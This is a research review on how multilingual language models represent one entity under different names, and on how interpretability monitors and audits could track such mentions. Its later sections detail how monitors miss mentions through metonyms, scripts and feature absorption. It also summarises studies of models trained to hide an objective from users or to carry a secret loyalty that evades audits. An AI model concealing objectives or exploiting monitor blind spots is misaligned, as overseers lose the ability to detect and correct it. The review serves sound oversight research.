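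Jinnai trained a related model to write all its reasoning in Japanese, even for English questions, and used the logit lens to examine the first token of that reasoning. The original Qwen-3 shifted towards English in earlier layers than the new model. But the new model closely matched its predecessor, which had already had extra training on Japanese text, until the last few layers, where only the predecessor turned to English. The choice of language for the written reasoning may therefore come late, after similar processing in the earlier layers. Jinnai treats the lens results as suggestive, and could not distinguish Japanese from Chinese at the token level.

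Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared languages more directly in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*. They gave three reasoning models the same mathematics problems in 11 languages and made them reason in the language of the question. The logit lens showed the correct number rising through the ranking of possible tokens in much the same way in every language. But this can't show whether English was involved, because a number such as 42 looks the same in German and English.

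Liu and colleagues therefore also compared hidden states, and found that the German, Russian and Chinese states were more similar to the English ones than the Japanese or Telugu states were. German remained close to English even when the model got the problem wrong, so the similarity wasn't just a result of reaching the same answer. They interpret this as reasoning that centres on English. But similarity is symmetric, so it shows that German and English problems lead to similar states, not that the model converts the German ones into English.

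### Could "Vereinigte Staaten" appear as "United States"?

None of these studies reports a separate result for this kind of name. Applying the logit lens to the German name's hidden state can't answer the question, because at the end of "Vereinigte Staaten" the lens shows what might come next, such as "von" in the longer form "Vereinigte Staaten von Amerika". A researcher has to apply the lens just before the model writes the name, for example when it is asked to translate the French "États-Unis" into German, and check whether "United" appears in the middle layers before "Vereinigte" does.

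"United" alone could also be the start of "United Kingdom" or "United Nations". Zhong and colleagues developed a way to handle words with several tokens. They read the probability of the first token at a given layer, add that token to the prompt, read the probability of the next one at the same layer, and multiply:

P("United States") = P("United") × P("States" after "United")

If "United" had a probability of 0.5 and "States" had a probability of 0.8 after it, the full name would get 0.4. But adding "United" also puts an English word into the prompt, which by itself makes "States" more likely. Only the first token's probability is evidence that the model uses English without an English word being added to the prompt. A name that is a single token in English and looks quite different in German, possibly "Austria" and "Österreich", would be easier to interpret.

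If names follow the same pattern as common nouns, the English name should appear in Llama-2 and be weaker or absent in Apertus and BLOOM. A model could still connect the German and English names when the English one is absent, because BLOOM represents translations similarly without any English that the lens can detect.

Entities without an established English name would separate the explanations better. The Finanzamt Neukölln, for example, is the tax office for a district of Berlin, and an English writer would have to describe it or keep the German name. A model that translated everything into English would have to represent it as something like "Neukölln tax office". If the model used language-neutral concepts, the lens might still show "tax", but the rest of the hidden state could distinguish this office from every other tax office in Berlin. Chinese and Japanese names are a less clear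 case, since a model can always romanise them.

None of the studies discussed here reports results for such entities. A researcher could adapt the patching test suggested earlier for "美国" by copying the hidden state for a local German organisation into an English question about when it was founded. If the model gave the right year, and the name contained no clue to the year, that would show that the model can use information about the organisation in an English sentence without having an English name for it.

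## Why does a model know a fact about an entity in one language and not in another?

When Llama-2 had to name the capital of Canada in Chinese, it answered "多伦多" (Toronto). In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens to look at the model's middle layers and found "Ottawa" there, in English. The model had retrieved the right city but produced the wrong one when it switched to Chinese.

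A model can fail to answer a question like this at any of three stages. It may not recognise the foreign name, so that "加拿大" doesn't lead to what it learned about Canada. It may recognise the name but not retrieve the fact. Or, as here, it may retrieve the fact but not express it in the language of the question. If all three stages are necessary and each succeeds 90% of the time, the model answers correctly in only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of cases. But a model that has often seen a Chinese sentence about Canada's capital can repeat it without going through all three stages.

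*X-FACTR* (2020), an early test in 23 languages, found that multilingual models recalled almost 50% of facts in only one language. In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on 10,000 facts about countries in 13 languages and found that they also often failed to give a fact in one language that they knew in another.

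### Measuring recognition by translation

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* that many of these failures come from poor entity alignment, where a model does not reliably match an entity's names across two languages. They tested 12 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families. OLMo 2 learned mainly from English text, while the other three had much more multilingual training data.

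The questions came from KLAR, a dataset by Wang and colleagues with 2,619 facts in 17 languages. Almost a quarter of the facts are about official languages and about a fifth are about capitals, but only 51 are about the headquarters of organisations. The results therefore apply better to countries and cities than to companies.

To measure alignment, Liu and colleagues had the models translate names. A model saw three example pairs, such as the Japanese and English names of France, and then had to translate "イギリス" as "United Kingdom". They tested both directions and averaged the two accuracies, so a model that translated 80% of the names from Japanese to English and 60% from English to Japanese would score 0.70. They measured alignment separately for the subject of each fact (Canada) and for its object, the answer (Ottawa).

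Cross-lingual consistency is the degree to which a model gives the same correct answer to the same question in two languages. Liu and colleagues measured it with the Jaccard index:

consistency = facts right in both languages / facts right in at least one

Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions in English and Japanese, and gets 70 right in English, 50 right in Japanese and 45 right in both. It gets 70 + 50 − 45 = 75 right in at least one language, so its consistency is 45/75, or 0.60. Unlike the simplest scores for aliases, this measure excludes facts that the model gets wrong in both languages.

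Across the 136 pairs formed by the 17 languages, consistency rose with alignment in every model, with a correlation above 0.7 for subjects and above 0.5 for objects. Liu and colleagues suggest that subject alignment matters more because the question contains the subject but not the object. Consistency was also almost always lower than object alignment. This is partly a product of the design, since a model has to write the same Chinese word to translate "Ottawa" as to name Canada's capital.

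### Two consistency figures for one model

Liu and colleagues give two figures for each model's consistency. Gemma 3 12B answered correctly in both languages in 64% of cases, but its consistency score, a Jaccard index, is 0.78. The 64% is a share of all the facts, while the Jaccard index is a share of only those that the model got right in at least one language.

The published score divides the share of facts a model gets right in both languages by the share it gets right in at least one. Gemma's average accuracy in a single language was 0.73, and its share right in both was 0.64. For a typical pair of languages, the share right in at least one is therefore about 0.73 + 0.73 − 0.64 = 0.82, and 0.64/0.82 gives the published 0.78. The same calculation for OLMo 2 13B, with an accuracy of 0.43 and 24% of facts right in both languages, gives 0.39, which also matches its published score. The lower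 figure for each model, 0.64 for Gemma and 0.24 for OLMo, measures how often it is right in both languages.

### Does failed recognition cause the inconsistency?

A correlation across language pairs between poor alignment and inconsistent answers doesn't show that poor alignment causes the inconsistency. A model that has seen little Hebrew will probably be bad at translating Hebrew names and at answering Hebrew questions, even if neither weakness causes the other. A fairer test would compare language pairs in which the model has similar accuracy, or names within one pair that appear equally often in the training text.

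Liu and colleagues also looked at individual facts, counting a fact as aligned for two languages if the model correctly translated its subject or its object in at least one direction. In every model, fewer than 10% of unaligned facts were consistent. In the Gemma and Qwen models, more than 99% of consistent facts were aligned.

The second result is weaker than it sounds, because more than 99% of all facts were aligned in Gemma 3 12B, including those it answered inconsistently. By this measure, failed alignment can explain almost none of the 36% of cases in which Gemma did not answer correctly in both languages. OLMo 2 1B is a better test, since 41% of its facts were unaligned. But it answered only 12% of all facts correctly in both languages, so a rate below 10% for the unaligned ones may not be much worse than its average.

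The requirement of one success in four is also lenient. A model might fail to translate between "Canada" and "カナダ" in either direction but still translate "Ottawa" into "オタワ". The fact would count as aligned even though the model had shown no sign of recognising Canada in Japanese. A stricter rule would label more facts as unaligned and might explain more of the failures.

A model can translate a name correctly without having a single representation for both versions. It can copy "Ottawa" from French into English without knowing what the name refers to, or spell out an unfamiliar Russian name in Latin letters. It could also have learned "美国" and "United States" as a pair of words while storing facts separately for each.

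The translation test can also miss an entity that the model recognises. A translation counts as correct only if it contains the expected name, and KLAR includes formal names such as the Spanish for "Kingdom of the Netherlands". If the expected English name is equally formal, a model that writes "the Netherlands" fails even though it has identified the country.

### Adding the English name to the question

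Liu and colleagues got stronger evidence by changing only the name of the subject in each question. They either replaced it with the English name or added the English name in brackets. In the Japanese question about the capital of France, "フランス" became "France" or "フランス (France)". The rest of the question stayed in Japanese, and the answer still had to be in Japanese.

| Model | Right in both languages, of all facts | Consistency, original question | English name instead | English name added |
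|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 64% | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52% | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24% | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 12% | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

In all 12 models, adding the English name worked better than using it alone. It also raised accuracy, from 0.43 to 0.56 for OLMo 2 13B and from 0.73 to 0.76 for Gemma 3 12B. OLMo 2 13B and 7B improved the most, presumably because they can recall many facts in English that they can't recall from a foreign name. In the multilingual families, larger models improved less.

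Putting the English name in the question closed only about a quarter of the gap between each model's original consistency and a perfect score of 1, for both Gemma 3 12B and OLMo 2 13B. If the English name solved the recognition problem, most of the remaining inconsistency must arise after recognition. This estimate is rough because the English name may also make the model process the whole question more like an English one, which could help it retrieve the fact.

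Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Spanish and Japanese names on four models. For OLMo 2 13B, adding the Spanish name raised consistency to 0.53, almost as much as adding the English one did, while adding the Japanese name raised it only to 0.43. Spanish names often resemble English ones, so this result doesn't show whether the model benefits from English itself or from familiar spellings. When the Japanese name replaced the original, the model's accuracy fell from 0.43 to 0.27, but its consistency rose slightly, from 0.39 to 0.41. Using the same unfamiliar name in every question apparently made the model fail on more of the same facts.

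The method is limited as a practical remedy because it needs the correct English name for every entity. KLAR supplied these names, but a user would have to know them already or rely on a translation system, which may do poorly on the same obscure entities as the model.

### Which stage fails most often?

Wang and colleagues compared questions that Llama-2-7B and BLOOM-560M answered correctly with questions that the models got right in English but wrong in another language. They used the logit lens to track the ranking of three answers across the layers: the correct one in English, the correct one in the language of the question, and the wrong one that the model gave. In the middle layers, both correct answers rose in the ranking, much as they did when the model answered correctly. The wrong answer overtook them only in the final layers.

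Wang and colleagues concluded that models fail mainly when they switch to the language of the question. To repair this, they bypassed the last layers. For each language, they used questions the model had answered correctly to fit a linear formula that predicts the final hidden state from an earlier one, as the tuned lens does. They then used this formula in place of the last layers for every question. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama-2-7B and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM-560M. Translating the questions into English and the answers back was much less accurate, at 53.9% and 28.0%. In both models, the gain from the bypass equals only about 15% of the original errors. This figure may underestimate the share of errors made in the last layers, since a linear formula can't correct all of them.

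In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found instead that most of Llama-3.2-3B's errors arose before it retrieved the answer. They tested facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, and checked whether the correct English answer ever became the top word in the middle layers. The model answered 21.3% of the questions correctly. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English answer did appear in the middle layers, but the model failed to express it. The other 78.3% were failures at an earlier stage.

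The two results conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues studied only errors on facts that the model knew in English, which excludes many failures of retrieval. They also plotted average rankings instead of counting the errors of each type. The model that Lu and colleagues studied got far more questions wrong. Their figure of 78.3% is probably somewhat too high, because the logit lens can miss an answer that the model represents in a form unlike any English word.

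Lu and colleagues then tested each stage by intervening. When they asked the same model just to translate the answers, it was right 56.1% of the time, so it could often write a word that it had failed to produce when answering a question. They subtracted the average hidden state for factual questions from the average for translation prompts, and added the difference to the hidden state at layer 21. This raised the share of correct final answers from 39.6% to 67.7% among cases where the right English answer was present inside the model.

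The change aimed at the earlier failures was to average hidden states from prompts with five worked examples and add twice this average at layer 3. With both changes, accuracy rose by 19 percentage points on average and by up to 37.6 points in the weakest language. Accuracy was higher still when the five examples were in the prompt itself.

The vector in the second intervention is an average over many entities, relations and languages, so it can't identify the country or musician in a question. If the vector enables the model to answer correctly, the model must already have recognised the name. Some of the 62 early failures were therefore problems of retrieval rather than recognition, a point Lu and colleagues don't discuss. As in the tests with aliases, lucky guesses could explain a few of the repaired answers.

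Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence about names in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* They copied the hidden state at the last token of an English question into the same position in a question in another language. The copied state carried the relation, such as "capital of", and the language of the answer, and the model used both to answer about the entity named in the other language. This suggests that the model represents the name in a form largely independent of language.

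This experiment used only questions that the models had answered correctly. EuroLLM, one of the three models, got 2,332 facts right in English but only 42 in Japanese, so Fierro and colleagues left Japanese out of its analysis. Their result covers only names that a model recognises, and can't show what happens with names it doesn't recognise or how many of those there are.

### Do larger models keep languages apart?

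Larger models may not solve the problem, because their languages can be further apart than in smaller models. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, found this in two model families, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. They gave the models multiple-choice questions on reading comprehension, general knowledge and common sense, and compared how strongly the intermediate layers favoured each answer in English and in the language of the question. English dominated the middle layers of smaller models, but in Gemma 2 27B, answers in the language of the question had the higher probability from layer 22 onwards.

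The larger models were more accurate but gained relatively little in consistency. Lim and colleagues suggest that these models have enough capacity to store and retrieve knowledge separately in different languages. By contrast, Lindsey and colleagues compared two Claude models and found that the more capable one shared more features across languages. Both findings could be true, because a model can share many features between languages while its internal representations still lie closer to Chinese words than to English ones as it prepares a Chinese answer.

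Lim and colleagues also averaged the difference between hidden states for the same questions in English and another language, and added a multiple of this average to the hidden state for new questions. This moved the model's processing towards English. Smaller models became more accurate and more consistent with their English answers, while larger ones benefited less. In Qwen 2.5 32B, the change sometimes increased consistency but reduced accuracy.

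None of these questions asked for a fact about a named entity the way KLAR's do, so the results may not apply to names. But they are consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that adding English names helped larger multilingual models less than smaller ones.

### Do new facts spread to other languages?

Separate storage would also affect how a model learns new facts. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed OLMo-7B, a model trained mainly on English, over the course of its training. Across languages, the model recalled facts more accurately when they appeared often in the training text. It also learned some rare facts in languages other than English, mainly through transfer between languages. Frequent repetition seems to be more dependable than transfer, though.

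Knowledge editing would be a cleaner test, because a researcher could change a fact in English and immediately ask for it in Chinese. None of the studies in this section did this, so they don't show how often edits carry over. Their results do suggest that an edit made under "Canada" would carry over only if it affected the representation that "加拿大" leads to and the later layers then expressed the new answer in Chinese. Fierro and colleagues found that feed-forward blocks in the later layers help produce the answer in multilingual models, and warn that editing methods should not target only the early ones.

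As with aliases, a fair test would use only facts that the model already knew under both names. It would also check that the model could translate the new answer, because the edit might otherwise fail only because the model didn't know the Chinese word.

### When the question itself is at fault

Some apparent gaps in knowledge come from badly formed questions. Many multilingual tests translate a sentence template and a list of names separately, then insert the names into the template. In languages whose words change with gender or case, the result is often ungrammatical. For example, one Russian test sentence used the masculine form of "was born" for the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya, a woman (Semenov and Sennrich, 2025, *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*).

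They compared such sentences with Google Translate's translations of complete English sentences. With these translations, the share of facts for which Llama-2-7B ranked the correct answer first rose from 51.2% to 58.6% in Russian and from 57.9% to 67.0% in Czech, but barely changed in Croatian. Part of the gap between English and some other languages therefore comes from a flaw in the test.

The form of the name can be unnatural too. Russian Wikipedia puts the surname first in the titles of its articles about people, as in "Ковалевская, Софья Васильевна". This looks as odd in the middle of a Russian sentence as "Kovalevskaya, Sofya" would in an English one. A model might recognise her less reliably in this form even if it has learned many facts about her. Semenov and Sennrich's overall scores don't separate the effect of names from the effect of grammar.

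KLAR also inserts names into fixed sentence patterns, so Liu and colleagues' results may have the same weakness. Russian requires the genitive form of "Canada" in "the capital of Canada", but readers don't expect a name in Latin letters to change its form. Replacing the Russian name with the English one might therefore help partly by hiding a grammatical mistake.

### One territory, different owners

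A model can also recognise an entity in two languages but give different answers about it, because people who write in those languages disagree. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, studied this with 251 disputed territories. They asked models which country each territory belongs to, in English and in the languages of the countries that claim it, a total of 726 questions in 49 languages.

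For territories with a known controlling country, they compared how often a model named that country when the question was in its own language (C) and when it was in the language of another claimant (N):

bias = (C − N) / N

For a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, C was 76.9% and N was 63.2%, which gives a bias of about 22%. The model was more likely to say that a country owned a territory when the question was in that country's language.

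GPT-4's bias changed with the role it was given, even though the name of the territory stayed the same. Li and colleagues found that the bias fell to about 10% when they instructed the model to answer as a UN peacekeeper, and rose to about 34% when they told it to answer as a citizen of the claimant country. The instructions must have changed which claim the model favoured, so a failure to recognise the name is a poor explanation for the bias.

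GPT-4's answers about Crimea also suggest that it identified the place the questions meant. Its answer in Russian was that Crimea belonged to Russia, though other countries recognise it as part of Ukraine. Its answer in Ukrainian was that Crimea belonged to Ukraine and that the annexation was illegal. But for Taiwan, its answer was the Republic of China in both traditional and simplified Chinese, so a dispute doesn't always lead to different answers.

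These results are out of date for current models, but the distinction still matters for anyone who compares answers across languages. An undisputed question about the same place can help separate the two causes. If a model correctly says in both Russian and Ukrainian that Crimea lies on the Black Sea, but names a different owner in each, it has recognised the peninsula in both languages. If it also gets the sea wrong in one of them, its answer about ownership may reflect missing knowledge rather than a political position.

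## How reliably could a monitor track one entity under all its names?

Questions like those about Crimea show how a model answers under each name, but only when someone asks them. A monitor would instead run alongside the model and raise an alert whenever the model processes a mention of a chosen state, firm or person. It can fail by missing a mention or by raising an alert for something else.

The simplest monitor searches the text for names on a list. A monitor can also read the model's hidden states with a probe, a sparse-autoencoder feature or a method that describes the states in words.

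| Instrument | What it needs | What it misses | What it wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of names | Every name in every language | Unlisted names and indirect descriptions | Other things with the same name |
| Probe | Labelled mentions, and new training for each model | Names too unlike those in its training data | Related entities and topics |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | A trained autoencoder and a feature that seems to stand for the entity | Mentions that activate other features instead | Anything else that activates the feature |
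| Description in words | A way to search the descriptions for the entity | Entities that the method can't put into words | Words that several entities share, or details the method invents |

### Why one recall figure is not enough

Recall is the share of an entity's mentions that the monitor catches. This table uses invented numbers for a monitor that looks for mentions of the United States.

| Name in the text | Mentions | Recall | Mentions caught |
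|---|---|---|---|
| "United States" | 500 | 98% | 490 |
| "America" | 250 | 90% | 225 |
| "Washington", meaning the government | 150 | 50% | 75 |
| Foreign forms, such as "美国" | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| All names | 1,000 | 87% | 870 |

The monitor's overall recall is 87%, but it misses half of the metonyms. Overall recall is a weighted average, Σ wᵢrᵢ, where wᵢ is the share of mentions that use the i-th kind of name and rᵢ is the recall for that kind. "United States" accounts for so many of the mentions that the average hides the poor recall for "Washington".

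Overall recall also depends on how often the text uses each name. In diplomatic reports, "Washington" might account for 500 of the 1,000 mentions, "United States" for 250, "America" for 150 and foreign forms for 100. The same monitor would then catch 250 + 245 + 135 + 80 = 710 mentions, a recall of 71%.

Recall doesn't measure false alarms. Suppose the text in the table also contains 99,000 mentions of other things, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them. It would raise 990 false alarms alongside its 870 correct alerts, so 47% of its alerts would be right.

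### How far a plain list can go

*From Location Phrases to Geographic Entities* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of LinkedIn's people search, provides evidence for the strength of a list. The search has to match phrases such as "greater Boston area" to entries in a database of places, and the study compared two ways of adding new aliases. One was to add them to a table that the system searches for exact matches. The other used a learned index, in which a small language model turns each place's description into a vector and the system returns the places closest to the search phrase. To add "SLC" for Salt Lake City to the index, the team put it in the city's description and recomputed that one vector.

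Adding the new aliases to the table raised the share of searches that ranked the right place first from 0.02 to 0.94. Adding them to the learned index raised it from 0.18 to 0.64. In searches for canonical names, the share with the right place among the first five results fell by 2.1 percentage points with the index and 0.2 with the table.

The team tested the table on the same aliases they had just added, so 0.94 measures how well a list works when someone has already found the names. The starting scores are a better guide to unlisted names. The learned index did better there, but still failed more than four times in five. The study covers search, not the internal states of a model reading or writing text, but a monitor for a country whose names are well documented should probably start with a list.

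Shared names are harder for a list to handle. In the LinkedIn test, only 3.4% of the aliases referred to more than one place. In a separate test by Li and colleagues on GeoNames, a public database of places, 29.5% of the alias-place pairs used a name that several places share. Including "Washington" in a list would flag the state as well as the government, while leaving it out would miss both.

A list of names also can't detect an entity that the text never names. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas, but a search for "Texas" in the prompt would have found nothing. A monitor needs access to the model's internal activity to detect such cases.

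### Recognising a name without identifying its bearer

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish names a model knows from names it doesn't. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then scored each feature at the last token of the name:

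separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

For features that detect unknown entities, they reversed the subtraction. They chose the features with the highest minimum score across the four entity types, so a feature that worked only for films would not qualify. They also excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens, which limits false alarms on ordinary text.

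The resulting features worked across all four types. "Michael Jordan" activated the feature for known entities, while "Michael Joordan" activated the one for unknown entities. So if a monitor for Jordan doesn't fire on "Joordan", that may be because the model didn't recognise the name, not because the monitor missed a representation of Jordan. But neither feature can identify Jordan, because "LeBron James" and "San Francisco" also activate the feature for known entities.

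Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested whether a similar signal survives a change of language. Brzezinka trained probes to distinguish well-known Polish people and places from invented ones, using the hidden state at the end of a question. The training questions were in Polish ("Kim jest …?") and the test questions in English ("Who is …?"), or vice versa. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen real entity above a randomly chosen invented one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

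On average, the probes kept 96–101% of their AUROC after the change of language in each of the six models tested, but they had been trained on the same entities in the other language. On entities that were not in their training data, they kept 98–100% in four Bielik models, which specialise in Polish, but only 74–93% in two of Google's Gemma-4 models. At 74%, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 in its original language would fall to 0.70, losing more than half of its advantage over guessing.

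Both versions of each question used the same name for the entity, so the experiment shows that a probe can still work when the words around a name change. It doesn't show that a probe can transfer from "United States" to "Stany Zjednoczone", the Polish name. Like the study by Ferrando and colleagues, it also measures familiarity rather than which entity the question is about.

Brzezinka also found that the signal depends on a model's training. In models developed for Polish or given further training on it, the average correlation between an entity's familiarity score and its Polish Wikipedia page views ranged from 0.28 to 0.57. In the Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models, the correlation was at most 0.11. Further training on Polish text raised it from 0.19 to 0.36 in a model based on Llama-3.1-8B. Someone who sets a monitor's alert threshold on one model should therefore recheck it after further training,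 even if the architecture stays the same.

None of the studies discussed so far, including the one by Sakata and colleagues, trained a probe to identify an entity under some of its names and then tested it on its other names.

### When one concept has several features

A sparse autoencoder may have no single feature for the United States, even if the language model represents the country in one way. In feature splitting, the autoencoder learns several narrow features where a person would expect one, such as separate features for the United States in trade news, in sport and in history. Autoencoders with more features tend to make finer divisions. A monitor that uses only the trade feature would miss the country in most reports about the Olympics.

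Feature absorption is harder to notice. Here a general feature seems to stand for the entity but stays inactive for certain mentions, because a more specific feature has taken over its role. The training objective can encourage this. Suppose that the hidden state for "Washington", meaning the government, is

h = u + w

where u is a direction for the United States, w is a direction for the word "Washington", and the two are perpendicular and have length 1. With one feature for each direction, the autoencoder rebuilds h exactly, using two activations of 1. The sparsity penalty λ‖a‖₁ is then 2λ. A single feature that points along (u + w)/√2 can also rebuild h exactly, with an activation of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ.

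If "Washington" is common enough, training can therefore favour a combined feature for it and leave the general United States feature inactive there. The hidden state still contains the information about the country, since u · h = 1, and a probe along u would detect it. But a monitor that uses the general feature would systematically miss "Washington". Someone who checked only that feature's strongest examples might keep seeing "United States" and notice nothing wrong.

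Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, measured how often features stay inactive on text that their labels seem to describe. The experiment used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic, and a program can convert between the two without changing any words. Karne selected features in Gemma-3-27B that were active for both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described a topic or meaning. This table shows how often those features were inactive for other versions of the same sentence.

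| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

English and Russian have an advantage here because Karne used them to select the features. The two Serbian versions make a fairer comparison, since they differ only in script. At layer 53, the features were inactive about 1.35 times as often for the Cyrillic version as for the Latin one. One feature labelled "political leaders" was active for a sentence about a leader called Hu in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian.

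Absorption or splitting could explain some of these misses. Karne notes that a more general feature may have been active instead, but did not test this. The model may also have represented the content less clearly in Serbian. The measurements come from the last token of each sentence, so they concern the content of the whole sentence rather than the name of an entity. They are still a reason not to assume that a feature labeled "United States" will reliably detect "美国" or "США" (the Russian abbreviation for the United States).

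One remedy is to watch a group of features and raise an alert when any of them is active. This reduces misses but increases false alarms. If ten features each wrongly respond to 0.1% of mentions of other entities, and their errors are independent, the group will wrongly flag almost 1% of those mentions. At that rate, false alarms outnumbered correct alerts in the invented example above.

### Putting hidden states into words

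Methods that describe hidden states in words don't require a researcher to choose a feature or train a probe for each entity. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed one called the Jacobian lens. Like the logit lens, it produces a ranked list of words for a hidden state. But it first estimates how a small change to that state would affect the final hidden states at the same and later tokens, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

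J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

p = softmax(U norm(J h))

Here U is the unembedding matrix, and "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before its output. If J left h unchanged, the result would be the logit lens. The averaging is meant to find words that the model could use at some point, not just the word it is about to write.

The lens can detect an entity that the text doesn't name, which a list of names would miss. In one set of prompts, a model had to infer an unstated intermediate answer, such as China, before it could reply. The intermediate answer appeared in the lens. Replacing it with another changed the reply to match for 70% of 50 prompts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the lens was detecting something that the model used.

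The lens has only one direction per vocabulary token, but many names span several tokens. When Sonnet 4.5 represented the Golden Gate Bridge internally, one of the words in the lens's output was "bridge". A monitor that searched for this word would also flag London Bridge. Gurnee and colleagues propose extensions for longer phrases but expect that others can improve on them.

They also report few results that involve several languages. When they asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. Replacing these English words with "long" and "longer" inside the model changed its answer to the Chinese word for "long". In another test, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" as the model's internal word for the language of a passage. When asked for a famous author in that language, the model named Victor Hugo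 instead of Gabriel García Márquez.

Neither experiment follows one entity's name across languages. They don't show whether "美国" would appear in the lens as "America", as "美国" or as both, so a monitor might still need a list of aliases to search the lens's output.

Another limit is that the model may be using information about an entity even when that entity doesn't appear in the lens. In the passage about languages, the model kept writing fluent Spanish after the change from "Spanish" to "French", so it must also have held information about the language in a form that the change didn't affect. In a related test, it broke lines at about the right length although no numbers appeared in the lens.

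Other methods describe a hidden state in whole phrases or sentences, so they can express longer names. Gurnee and colleagues warn that these methods take much more compute and can produce content that isn't in the hidden state. For a monitor, a mention of a country produced this way would be a false alarm.

### How to test a monitor

A sound test would exclude some of the entity's names from the training data, as well as some sentences. A researcher could train a probe on "United States" and "America", test it on "the US", "Washington" and "美国", then repeat the process with different names excluded.

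The names should include several scripts, and Serbian again allows a precise comparison. "Sjedinjene Američke Države" and "Сједињене Америчке Државе" are the same Serbian name for the United States in two alphabets, so a difference in recall between them can't come from their meaning. Initialisms should be a separate group, since language models often failed to recall facts about entities named that way.

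To measure false alarms, the test needs difficult negatives, such as George Washington, the state of Washington, South America and the United Kingdom. It also needs a large sample of ordinary text, because difficult negatives alone can't show how often the monitor would raise false alarms in use. The researcher should set the alert threshold before looking at any test data.

The rule that Ferrando and colleagues used to choose features suggests a stricter summary than overall recall:

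score = lowest recall for any type of name − false-alarm rate

In the invented example, this gives 0.50 − 0.01 = 0.49, compared with an overall recall of 0.87. The score would improve only if the monitor recognised more metonyms or raised fewer false alarms. The separate results should still appear beside the score, since a user who cares only about formal documents may not mind low recall for metonyms.

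Each type of name also needs enough examples. If a monitor catches half of 150 metonyms, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points, but with 20 metonyms it is about 22. These margins assume that the examples are independent, and a hundred sentences that all use "Washington" would provide little evidence of how well the monitor catches "the White House".

A monitor can miss a name for two reasons, and asking the model factual questions can help tell them apart. If the model can answer questions about a basketball team under the name "Taugrés" but the monitor doesn't flag the name, the monitor has probably missed a representation that the model can use. If the model can't answer any, it may not have connected the name with the team. A user who wants to catch every mention would count both cases as misses, while a user interested in what the model recognises might count only the first.

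The researcher should also compare any internal monitor with a list of names at the same false-alarm rate. Combining the two could help, but perhaps less than their separate scores suggest. If each misses 10% of mentions and their errors are independent, together they miss only 1%. But the list is more likely to omit a rare name, and the model is more likely to represent it poorly, so the two would often miss the same mentions.

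### What have audits searched for?

In a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, auditors searched for an objective that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers during training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this from users. Interpretability methods based on sparse autoencoders could uncover the objective. But the objective did not involve loyalty to a state, firm or person, so the auditors had no entity whose names they could vary.

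Gurnee and colleagues later used the Jacobian lens on the same model, searching for "reward" and "bias" among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's answers. Both words appeared regularly, even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", and neither appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. With the logit lens, they found neither word in the model that had the objective. But the researchers already knew what they were looking for, and the result doesn't show how well a search for other words for the same objective would have worked.

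*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) is the closest case to a search for a favoured entity. It tested whether auditors could detect a planted loyalty to one politician in a model. Methods that examined only the model's inputs and outputs rarely detected it, even when the auditors knew who the politician was. The controls replaced that politician with others, which tests whether the loyalty is specific to one person. The main results don't compare different names for the same politician.

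These audits therefore don't establish how well a search under one name covers an entity's other names. Even a monitor that recognised every name couldn't detect a model's loyalty to a politician by itself, because it would raise the same alert whether the model praised the politician, criticised them or only mentioned their date of birth. An auditor would also need to compare how the model treats that politician with how it treats others in the same situation.
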